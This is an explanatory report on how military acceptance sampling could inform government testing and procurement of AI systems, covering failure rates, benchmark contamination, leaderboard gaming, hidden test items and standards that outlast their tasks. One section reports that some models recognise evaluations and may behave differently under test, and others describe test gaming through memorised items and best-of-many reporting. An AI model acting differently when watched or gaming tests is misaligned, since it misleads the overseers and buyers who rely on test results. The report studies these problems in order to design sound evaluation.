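Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate is unacceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For safety equipment that rarely has to operate, the strictest level of an industrial standard requires less than a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure each time the equipment is needed. By the zero-failure formula, a buyer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to support the industrial figure with 95% confidence, and about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to support the aviation one. Engineers in these fields therefore also analyse designs, model how failures could occur and control the conditions of use.

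The same problem arises in ordinary office work. At 240,000 questions a year, a failure rate of 0.01% would still produce about 24 failures. That might be tolerable if each failure is a missing footnote, but not if the agent cancels a family's benefits. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

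The 1963 edition of MIL-STD-105 let the buyer have every unit inspected for critical defects. An agency can't test an AI system on every future task, but it can check every action as the system takes it. Software can block the system from deleting records or require a caseworker to approve each cancellation. The agency then relies on the block or the caseworker, so both need testing too. Sampling can show how often the system attempts a forbidden action, which helps the agency estimate how much work the checks will create.

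### Testing the switching rules on new versions

The switching rules depend on the results of five or ten lots in a row, which suited factories that delivered a lot every week or so. The table shows how long the same steps would take if each new version of an AI system counted as one lot. The last two rows use Brown and Rutemiller's figures for a plan with 80 units and an AQL of 1.0%.

| Step | One lot a week | New version every month | New version every three months |
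|---|---|---|---|
| Five lots, to return to normal inspection | 5 weeks | 5 months | 1 year 3 months |
| Ten lots, to qualify for reduced inspection | 10 weeks | 10 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Average time before sampling stops, 3% failure rate | 15 weeks | 1 year 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Average time before sampling stops, 2% failure rate | 6 months | 2 years 1 month | 6 years 3 months |

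If a new version came out every quarter, an agency would use a system with twice the intended failure rate for an average of more than six years before the rules stopped it. The contract would probably have ended by then. A buyer that kept each version for 14 months, as in the earlier example of a retired Claude model, would need almost six years to collect five lots.

The figures also assume a constant failure rate. The Department of Defense based its sampling concept on lots from "a stable environment", which a factory could provide by keeping the same machines and materials. A new model version may come from different training data and methods, so it can be much better or worse than the last one. Ten good versions are some evidence that a supplier is careful, but weak evidence that the eleventh will answer benefits questions correctly.

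The agency could instead treat each week's real questions as a lot. An inspector would draw 80 answers from the log each week and grade them, which takes just under seven hours at five minutes each. The switching rules would then run at their original speed. As long as the version, the manuals and the mix of questions stay the same, the agency can get a more reliable result by pooling the weekly samples. If it allows up to 13 failures among the 800 answers graded over ten weeks, a system with a 1% failure rate passes about 97% of the time. A system with a 2% failure rate passes about 27% of the time, compared with 78% on the single 80-task test.

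A new version breaks the series, and the agency has to start again with a test designed for a single lot. A specialist would need about 11 hours to grade the 132-question plan, well within the 30 days of overlap that GSA's clause is meant to provide for a major version. A 2,995-question test would take two specialists more than three weeks of full-time work, and the agency would need a new random draw each time if the supplier had seen the previous questions.

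## What happens when developers can prepare for the test?

If developers can see the test items in advance, a high score is much weaker evidence of how a system will do on other tasks. MIL-STD-105 avoided this problem even though anyone could read its tables, because the inspector drew a new sample from each lot. A lamp maker knew that the inspector would test 80 lamps from a lot of 1,000 and that the buyer would tolerate two defectives in that sample. It didn't know which 80 the inspector would pick, so it had to make the whole lot well enough.

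A public benchmark reveals the sample itself, as if the lamp maker had the serial numbers of the 80 lamps to be tested. If 5% of the lot were defective, the maker could replace the four or so bad lamps among those 80 and be certain to pass, even with about 46 defective lamps among the other 920. The same lot would pass only 23% of the time if the sample were drawn at random.

Partial knowledge of a test is enough to distort the result. Suppose a model fails 5% of new tasks but has memorised the answers to half the items in a fixed 80-item test. It can fail only on the other 40, so its chance of having two or fewer failures rises from 23% to 68%. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss test items.

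### How suppliers could exploit sampling inspection

The simplest way to game a random draw was to resubmit a rejected lot and hope for a luckier sample. A lot of lamps that is 5% defective has a 23% chance of passing a single inspection, a 54% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and a 93% chance in ten. The Department of Defense blocked this with the rules described earlier, which required the supplier to sort the whole lot before resubmitting it and kept the first rejection on the supplier's record. The authority responsible for inspection also chose whether the second inspection used the normal or the tightened plan.

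A supplier could also hide a bad batch by mixing it with good ones. Suppose one lot of 1,000 lamps is 10% defective and nine others are each 0.2% defective. The bad lot has about a 1% chance of passing on its own. If the supplier mixes all 10,000 lamps and divides them into ten lots, each new lot is about 1.2% defective and has a 93% chance of passing. The Department of Defense required each lot, as far as practicable, to contain units of one type made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time.

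The supplier's own staff handled the goods while the inspector drew the sample, so they might put the best units on top. The rules required the inspector to choose units at random, without regard to their quality. In double and multiple sampling, each sample had to be drawn from across the whole lot.

All these rules needed an inspector to enforce them, but they were enough to keep a published plan usable for decades. AI developers can use a version of the first trick by submitting many models and reporting only the best result. If the benchmark is public, they also have the test items in advance.

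### Contamination and faulty grading in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real repairs to 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the repair. It then changes the code, and automated tests that it can't see check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three engineers checking each one. Many developers used it to show how well their models could program.

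Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The company had audited 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned.
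- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had struggled with them, so the flaw rate is probably lower across the whole benchmark than among these tasks. But the audit alone found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of those would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

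Part of the evidence of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the setting had probably been added in a certain version of the software, which the model could have learned from the release notes.

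OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description. This shows that all three had seen at least some of the material in training, but the test didn't measure how much that raised their scores.

The two faults also made each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the description leaves out, a model that writes a correct solution under a different name fails, while one that remembers the original fix passes. A buyer who chose between them by score would pick the model that remembered the fix. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

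OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the share of its 731 public tasks solved by leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In one audit, AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken. A separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some of the broken tasks have overly lenient tests, which helps explain how a model could pass 80% of the set.

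If a contract had named SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 and then switched to the recommended replacement, it would have needed a third test before the end of the year.

### How far scores fall on unfamiliar tasks

Evaluators can measure the effect of preparation by changing the tasks slightly and testing again. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports such a comparison for 89 coding tasks. The modified versions have different requirements or starting code, with the tests updated to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, a drop of 15.8 points. Contamination may not explain all of each drop, because the modified tasks could be harder. If a buyer set a pass mark of 75%, though, both models would pass on the original tasks and fail on the modified ones.

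The researchers also looked for knowledge of hidden grading rules on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list the instructions they had received, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. An automated judge made these counts. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. Such ranges are fairly conventional in choral music, so the model could have guessed them, but the difference between the two versions is harder to explain by guessing.

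The clearest evidence comes from base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of these were in the input. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the output matched both the full question and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with the leaked items marked wrong.

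| Base model | Share of HumanEval coding tasks leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE-5.5-Flash from first place to last. This is harsh, because the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. Its true ability probably lies between the two averages, unless it has also memorised items the researchers didn't detect.

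Results from older models are more reassuring, at least for rankings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original wording of four benchmarks and again on paraphrased versions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. To check that the method could detect contamination, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test items, and found an average gain of about 19 percentage points on the original wording.

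The models in that study come from families several generations old, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and the ERNIE result suggests that contamination can now be uneven enough to change a ranking. A stable ranking would also do little to help a buyer who requires a minimum score. If contamination adds five points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but a contract that requires 80% will accept systems that would score 75% without contamination. AILuminate's grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, so they would be less sensitive to inflation that all models share.

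Models appear much more likely to have memorized a test's answers if the test is popular. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested 22 leading models on 12 datasets of molecular properties, looking for cases where a model recalled a published value digit by digit. Such recall was concentrated in five popular datasets, and the researchers found none in a recent dataset that they included as a control. This is a problem for an AI counterpart of MIL-STD-105. The military tables were no less useful once they became famous, but a benchmark named in thousands of contracts would become one of the most discussed tests in the world, and its items would spread as a result.

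### Reporting only the best result

Developers can still exploit a test with fresh questions if they can choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The questions keep changing, so a developer can't memorise them all. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the Arena let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

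Publishing only the best of several scores works for the same reason as resubmitting a rejected lot. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several tends to be a lucky one. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that published only the second score would have gained four places without improving its model. If a model's score varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical entries will on average be about 20 points too high.

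Real variants also differ in quality, so a company that tries many of them is partly choosing a better product. In a second experiment, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Choosing the better version is reasonable, but its published score will still be too high on average. A fair estimate would need a new test of the chosen version.

Developers could also train on data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data, increasing the Arena's share from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on the other tasks they measured. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competed on the leaderboard and believed the Arena had treated it unfairly. They disclosed this, and the experiment with identical models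 is simple enough to repeat.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposed that Chatbot Arena publish every result permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Both proposals resemble MIL-STD-105's rules for rejected lots. A public buyer could write both into a contract by specifying the exact version the supplier will submit and counting the first result.

### Models that recognise a test

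A lamp behaves the same way whether an inspector or a customer switches it on. Some AI models can recognise a test, and may then behave differently from how they would with real users. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this ability, a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A pass by such a model is therefore good evidence of how it behaves under test, but weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

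A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models stated that they were in a test. Still, the possibility that a model is behaving differently can be enough to make a result unusable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

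The problem is probably most serious for tests of honesty or safety, where a model can usually infer what the tester wants to see. It matters less for a tool that copies dates from forms. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve it, since a model can recognise a question it has never seen as the sort testers ask. A buyer can avoid most of the problem by grading a random sample of answers the system has already given to real users, as in the weekly inspection of a benefits help desk described earlier. Because the buyer picks the sample after the system has answered, nothing in the questions marks them as a test.

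### Publishing the method and hiding the items

When a test must take place before a system goes into use, the usual remedy is to publish the method and keep the items secret. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests how well models know Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 hidden ones. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 68.3% on the public items and 72.0% on the hidden ones, so there was no sign that publication had helped the models. *AusClinBench* notes that this comparison is not a test of contamination. Such a test would need a published digital fingerprint of the hidden set or a canary string, a unique marker that a model could reproduce only if it had seen it in training.

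They also wrote down a decision rule, which few benchmarks have, before running any model. The threshold is 95% accuracy, because they regarded one error in 20 as the least demanding standard they could defend. If the leading model's margin of error includes the threshold, the rule is to add more items instead of giving a verdict. With all 142 items, a model could make at most two errors and still have a 95% confidence interval wholly above the threshold. A supplier can read such a rule in advance and know what it has to achieve without knowing the hidden questions. MLCommons takes a similar approach in AILuminate, which has practice prompts and hidden official ones.

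The US government's main example is NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of tests on held-out items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* dates the announcement to 27 July 2026, and testing was due to begin in August. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists a published test plan for each of the first three tests.

| Test | What the model does | Number of trials | Measure |
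|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Reads images used in controlling tiny electronic devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Helps to check genetic variants shown in images | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Identifies emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

The organisations that contribute data get measurements of leading models on their own task without running the test themselves. Developers learn how their models compare with others on data that nobody could have trained on. NIST posts every system's results with the name of the organisation that submitted it. This prevents developers from withdrawing bad scores, as companies could on Chatbot Arena, although a developer could still enter several variants and advertise the best one.

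A purchasing officer could not yet do much with the scores. All three tests involve images, and the only model listed at launch was an unnamed example from autumn 2025. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones, and add that NIST doesn't endorse products. NIST plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. The programme is therefore better seen as a trial of a secret testing system that a future evaluation plan could use.

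Max Fenkell, who heads Scale AI's policy work, told FedScoop that the company had held out the data for DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it built with CAISSI, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. He said governments need their own tests for the same reason, and that the government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory work that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Chemists wrote the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them, and CAISSI and other government experts advised on the scope and question categories.

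*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results for more than 30 models. The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on such tasks without AI and about 48% with it. The models often recognised that a question could have harmful uses and answered it anyway.

DualChem shows why a hidden test still needs a published rule for interpreting the result. A high score means a model has more useful chemistry knowledge, which is good for a research laboratory but worrying for an official concerned with weapons. Scale's announcement gives no score at which a buyer should accept or reject a model. Fenkell said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

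### What hidden items cost

When a test is hidden, suppliers can't check it for faults. If a buyer rejects a lamp for being too dim, the maker can measure that lamp again, but a developer that fails a hidden test may get only a score. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because its engineers could read the tasks, the grading code and the models' attempts. If 30% of the items in a hidden test reject correct answers, a system that answers every sound item correctly will score 70% and miss a pass mark of 80%, and its developer won't be able to show why.

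The organisation that holds the items can reduce this risk by paying outside experts to audit them confidentially. It could also use AI agents, which OpenAI says have made faults in benchmarks much easier to find. A contract could let a supplier appeal to an independent reviewer with access to the disputed items. All of this costs money, and the supplier has to trust the reviewer.

Hidden test items also become less secret with each use. A tester with a copy of the model can run it on a closed computer system. When the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the tester has to send the questions there, and they may end up in the developer's logs. Singh and colleagues measured this kind of exposure on Chatbot Arena. When Cohere entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A contract can forbid training on such prompts, as GSA's March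 draft did, but a breach would be hard to prove.

A developer that can take a test often enough can work out the answers from its scores alone. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and the tester reports the exact number of correct answers. A developer could change one answer at a time and see whether the score rose or fell. After about 100 attempts, it would know the whole answer key. Few developers would be this crude, but one that repeatedly adjusts its model and keeps whatever raises the score is doing the same thing more slowly. The tester can limit the number of attempts or report only a pass or a fail, but honest developers would then learn less about what to improve.

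Secrecy can also hide a test's weaknesses from researchers and the public. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes two problems that holding items out doesn't prevent. A new question may be based on published material the model has already seen. For example, a test may ask a model to predict from old evidence which gene causes a disease, when the model's training data includes the later discovery. Or the question may follow a pattern so familiar that the model can answer it without the reasoning the test is supposed to measure. An outsider who could read the items might notice either problem. When the items are hidden, the public has to rely on the tester. Outside review is even harder for classified tests, such as those under Executive Order 14409.

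A buyer with a steady flow of its own work can avoid many of these problems by drawing a fresh sample for each test. The benefits agency could publish its entire plan, draw 132 questions from the latest month's log, and afterwards give the supplier every question and graded answer. The supplier could then contest any mistakes. It could also train its model on the released questions, but this would do little harm because the agency would draw its next sample from later questions. If the training raised the score on those too, the caseworkers would probably be getting better answers. Tests of general chatbots will still need hidden items because the developer has no such log for each future buyer. Chemical weapons tests will also need them, since nobody can wait for real misuse to supply the questions.

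## How could a standard outlast the tests it uses?

An AI evaluation standard could outlast its tests if the document that contracts cite contained only the method, and its publisher replaced the test tasks separately. MIL-STD-105 had much the same separation, since its tables stayed the same while every delivery supplied new units to test. This separation matters even more for AI evaluation, because a set of test tasks can lose its value within a year or two.

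### How quickly tests age

Edition D of MIL-STD-105 lasted from April 1963 to May 1989. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105 Rev. E* lists two notices to it, the second in March 1964, and then nothing for 25 years. Electronic products changed enormously in that time, but the probabilities behind the tables did not. The tables could still be improved, and ISO changed some of the acceptance and rejection numbers in its 1999 version, according to Vandenbemden's *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (2024).

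The Remote Labor Index is ageing much faster. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. They gave AI agents the same briefs, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July 2026. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

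Better models may explain only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center gave agents stronger tools, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise their work.

When the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects, the index was too hard for buyers to learn much from it about how agents differed. It could soon become too easy, because if the odds of success kept growing as they did between July and November, the best agent would score above 90% around the middle of 2027, less than two years after the launch. This projection is crude, since it rests on two scores that may come from different setups.

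A pass mark can become outdated faster than the tasks. A buyer who required a score of 5% in October 2025, twice the best score at the time, would have rejected every agent. By the following July, all three newly tested models met that mark.

OpenAI dropped the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after only 18 months. In the last six of those months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

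### Separating the method from the tasks

A contract could name the lasting document and require whichever edition of the tasks is in force when the supplier delivers a new version of its system. The parties could then keep the same clause for ten years even as the test questions change. The table shows one way to divide the material between the document and the tasks.

| Part of the plan | In the lasting document | Replaced as needed |
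|---|---|---|
| Tasks | How to write, check and draw them | The tasks and their answers |
| Running the test | Which settings to record | Current tools and time limits |
| Grading | How accurate a grader must be | The grader |
| Sample size | The table of sizes | Nothing |
| Pass rule | The level of performance required | The score that matches this level on the new tasks |
| Reporting | What to publish | The results |

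The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar distinction in its guidance. Evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders to judge the outputs they compare, but they may vary the prompts and settings to see each model at its best. A publisher that changes the grader between editions should therefore run the new grader on a sample of old answers, to see how much of any change in scores comes from the grading.

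The reporting rules could include an "audit trail", as described in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). It would contain audit results, any hidden grading requirements, checks for leaked tasks and a second score on any cleaner subset. If the second score was much lower, a buyer would know that the edition needed replacing.

Replacing tasks gradually is easier than replacing them all at once. A publisher with 1,200 tasks could replace the oldest 100 each month, so that none stayed in use for more than a year. The cost depends on the kind of task. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 past projects from freelancers at an average of $41 each, or about $22,500 in total. Only 207 passed the early rounds of selection, so each usable project cost about $109, not counting staff time for review and cleaning.

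### MLPerf's submission rounds

MLPerf is MLCommons' family of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. In its closed division, every entrant must use the same specified model, a rule that MLPerf (2021) presents as a way to limit overfitting and allow like-for-like comparison. In the 2020 timetable, the organisers froze the list of tests 12 weeks before the deadline and the rules six weeks before it, then published the results four weeks after it.

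Entrants run the tests on their own computers at their own expense, and members' fees support MLCommons. Entrants also review each other's submissions. Under MLPerf's rules, the review committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%, as long as the entrant corrects it in future rounds.

MLPerf changes its test models without changing the structure of the competition. In 2025 a task force replaced a training test based on GPT-3 with one based on the newer Llama 3.1 405B. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AI Inference v5.0 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the new test immediately attracted more entries than the old one had in earlier rounds. Kanter's *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) announced five new models and one updated model in a single round, with 24 organisations taking part. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* shows that version 6.1 has already followed.

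Frequent replacement makes progress hard to follow. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between versions that MLCommons lists as compatible. Yet MLCommons (2026) described even twice-yearly rounds as too slow for buyers when major models come out every few weeks, and planned to accept audited results at any time for a new test called MLPerf Endpoints.

### Face recognition and cryptography at NIST

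NIST has tested face recognition software continuously since 2017. Developers send a compiled program with a standard interface, and NIST runs it on images that it keeps secret, including visa and police photographs. The main measure for comparing two photographs also stays fixed. NIST sets the software so that it wrongly matches different people at a given low rate, then counts how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

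The programs change constantly, and NIST occasionally adds new collections of images. It keeps older collections in use for years, so anyone can compare newer programs with older ones. In 2018, for example, it reported that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a large database, down from 4% in 2014. The government pays for the tests, and developers enter for free. In the test that compares pairs of photographs, each developer may enter once every four months.

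NIST's face recognition test images have lasted partly because developers never receive them. It is harder to keep test material from a developer whose language model runs only on its own servers. NIST also sets no pass mark, so an agency that buys face recognition still has to choose one.

Cryptographic validation comes closer to a procurement rule. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, and US federal agencies have to use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. NIST has run the validation programme with Canada's government since 1995. The main requirements have had three editions, in 1994, 2001 and 2019. NIST keeps the list of approved encryption methods separately, so it can retire a weak method without rewriting the whole standard. For many of these methods, a NIST server also generates new test inputs for each product, so vendors can't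 rely on memorised answers from earlier tests.

The vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module and pays NIST a fee to review the results. The laboratory's work takes months, and in recent years vendors have often waited more than a year for the government's review. An AI developer could not work to that timetable, because a version that stays on sale for 14 months might be withdrawn before its certificate arrived.

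The cryptographic programme is the best legal model of the three, because its rules bind buyers and its technical lists can change separately. MLPerf is better at replacing tests quickly. An AI standard would need both that legal structure and MLPerf's speed, and the government's review would have to take weeks rather than a year.

### Keeping scores comparable when tasks change

If the new tasks are harder than the old ones, a score of 80% shows more ability in the new edition than in the old one. School examiners solve the same problem with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both editions. They analyse the results with item response theory, a family of statistical models used to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The simplest of these models is the formula introduced earlier for NIST's work, in which $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals the AI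 model's ability minus the question's difficulty, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer.

Suppose Model A answered 80% of the anchor items correctly on last year's edition. This year, Model B answers 90% of the same anchor items and 80% of the new items correctly. For simplicity, assume that all the anchor items are equally difficult, and set their difficulty at zero. Model A's ability is then $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, and Model B's is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. Model B's 80% score on the new items means that its ability exceeds their difficulty by 1.39, so their difficulty is $2.20 - 1.39 = 0.81$. Model A's ability exceeds that difficulty by $1.39 - 0.81 = 0.58$, which gives it an expected score of 64% on the new items.

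| | Anchor items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, tested last year | 80% | 64% (estimated) |
| Model B, tested this year | 90% | 80% |

A pass mark of 80% on the old items corresponds to 64% on the new ones. If the publisher left the mark at 80%, it would make the standard stricter without meaning to.

One model and a few anchor items are not enough to set a legal threshold. With 50 anchor items, the 95% interval around the 64% estimate runs from about 41% to 82%. If ten models of similar ability took both sets and their errors were independent, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 70%.

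Anchor items also have to stay secret longer than other items. Suppose Model B would have scored 80% on the anchors, but scored 90% because it had seen some of them in training. The new items would then look harder than they are, and the publisher would wrongly lower the pass mark from 80% to 64%. This would make the standard more lenient for every supplier, including those whose models had never seen the anchors. To catch this, the publisher could check whether models were improving faster on the anchors than on newly written items.

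Unlike school examiners, AI testers can also bring back last year's candidate. If Model A is open-weight, the publisher can store a copy and measure its score on the new items directly. AILuminate's reference system works in a similar way. Retesting stored models avoids the need for anchor items, but the publisher needs several of them because any one might happen to be unusually weak on the new tasks.

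A buyer that draws questions from its own records does not need linking. If a benefits agency's questions become harder, the agency wants the result to show a higher failure rate, because caseworkers will face those harder questions too.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. They used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. For each model they estimated a capability $C$, and for each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, which shows how sharply scores rise with capability:

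$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Adding the same amount to every $C$ and $D$ leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so someone has to fix the scale before the numbers can be interpreted. Ho and colleagues did this by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude Opus 4 has 2.26 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

A publisher could use such a scale to move a pass mark from one test to another. For example, a buyer might want a system at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The matching score would be 80% on an old test with a difficulty of 1.8 and a slope of 3, and 33% on a new test with a difficulty of 2.5 and the same slope.

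The scale also helps explain why tests become outdated so quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year. On a test with a slope of 3, that gain raises the best score from 50% to 84% in one year.

The method works only if enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so the researchers left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They also warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A standard's publisher would face this problem just when it had introduced new tasks and needed to set the pass mark.

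A single overall score also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Someone who chose a programming tool by its overall score could reject the better product. The scale is more useful for deciding when to retire a test, and how hard to make the next one, than for accepting or rejecting a system.

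### When a pass should expire

A new model version is the clearest reason for a pass to expire, because it may have different faults. But if every small change to the model, its instructions or its search tools cancelled the pass, suppliers would have a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

Cryptographic validation matches the amount of retesting to the size of the change. Under the 2001 edition, a vendor that changed less than 30% of a module's security-relevant features could have the laboratory retest only what the change affected. This would not work for a language model, since one new sentence in its instructions can alter every answer. A buyer should instead measure how the change affects the answers. For example, it could draw 59 questions at random from those the old system answered correctly. If the changed system also answers all 59 correctly, the buyer can be 95% confident that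 the change made fewer than 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

Expiry dates account for changes outside the system. Even if a model's files stay the same, its users may start asking different questions, and attackers may learn new ways to misuse it. Cryptographic certificates last five years. A year might suit an AI system whose use is stable, but results on its resistance to attack should probably expire sooner.

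GSA's clause relies largely on expiry by reported change, which works only if the supplier notices the change and reports it. The buyer can look for unreported changes by giving the system the same small set of questions every week. A sudden rise in failures would justify a full test.

A pass should also end when the publisher finds that the test was faulty. NIST can move an unchanged cryptographic module to a historical list if NIST stops approving a method the module uses. Agencies should not then choose that module for new systems. If an audit found that 30% of an edition's tasks were broken, as OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro did, buyers should likewise not rely on passes from that edition when choosing new systems. Suppliers who had done nothing wrong would need a free retest and time to take it.

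### Would the method age too?

A fixed method could become outdated too. The plans in the earlier sections suit systems that answer separate questions, with answers a grader can check in minutes. AI agents now work for hours on one project, and grading the result can take skill and special software. The July guidance from the International Network leaves agents out for related reasons, such as the need to design the tools and closed computer systems they use.

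Goode faced a similar problem in 1963 when adapting edition D's tables to tests of how long a product lasts. Goode used the Weibull distribution, a formula for how the risk of failure changes with age, to convert a required lifetime into the percentage of units expected to fail during a test. In the simplest case, where the risk stays constant, about 1% of lamps with an average life of 10,000 hours fail in the first 100 hours. A buyer can run 80 lamps for 100 hours and accept the lot if two or fewer fail. Under this plan, the buyer would accept 95% of lots that average 10,000 hours and about 25% of lots that average 2,000 hours. Goode's conversion factors came out in a separate report, so the Department of Defense did not have to change the standard.

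The publisher of an AI standard could issue a similar supplement in which one unit is a complete project. The Remote Labor Index already grades whole projects as acceptable or not, and its graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The formula for the sample still applies, although each unit costs more. The Center for AI Safety budgeted $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, so testing 80 projects would cost up to $4,000 or $12,000 before paying the graders. That is affordable for a contract worth $1 million.

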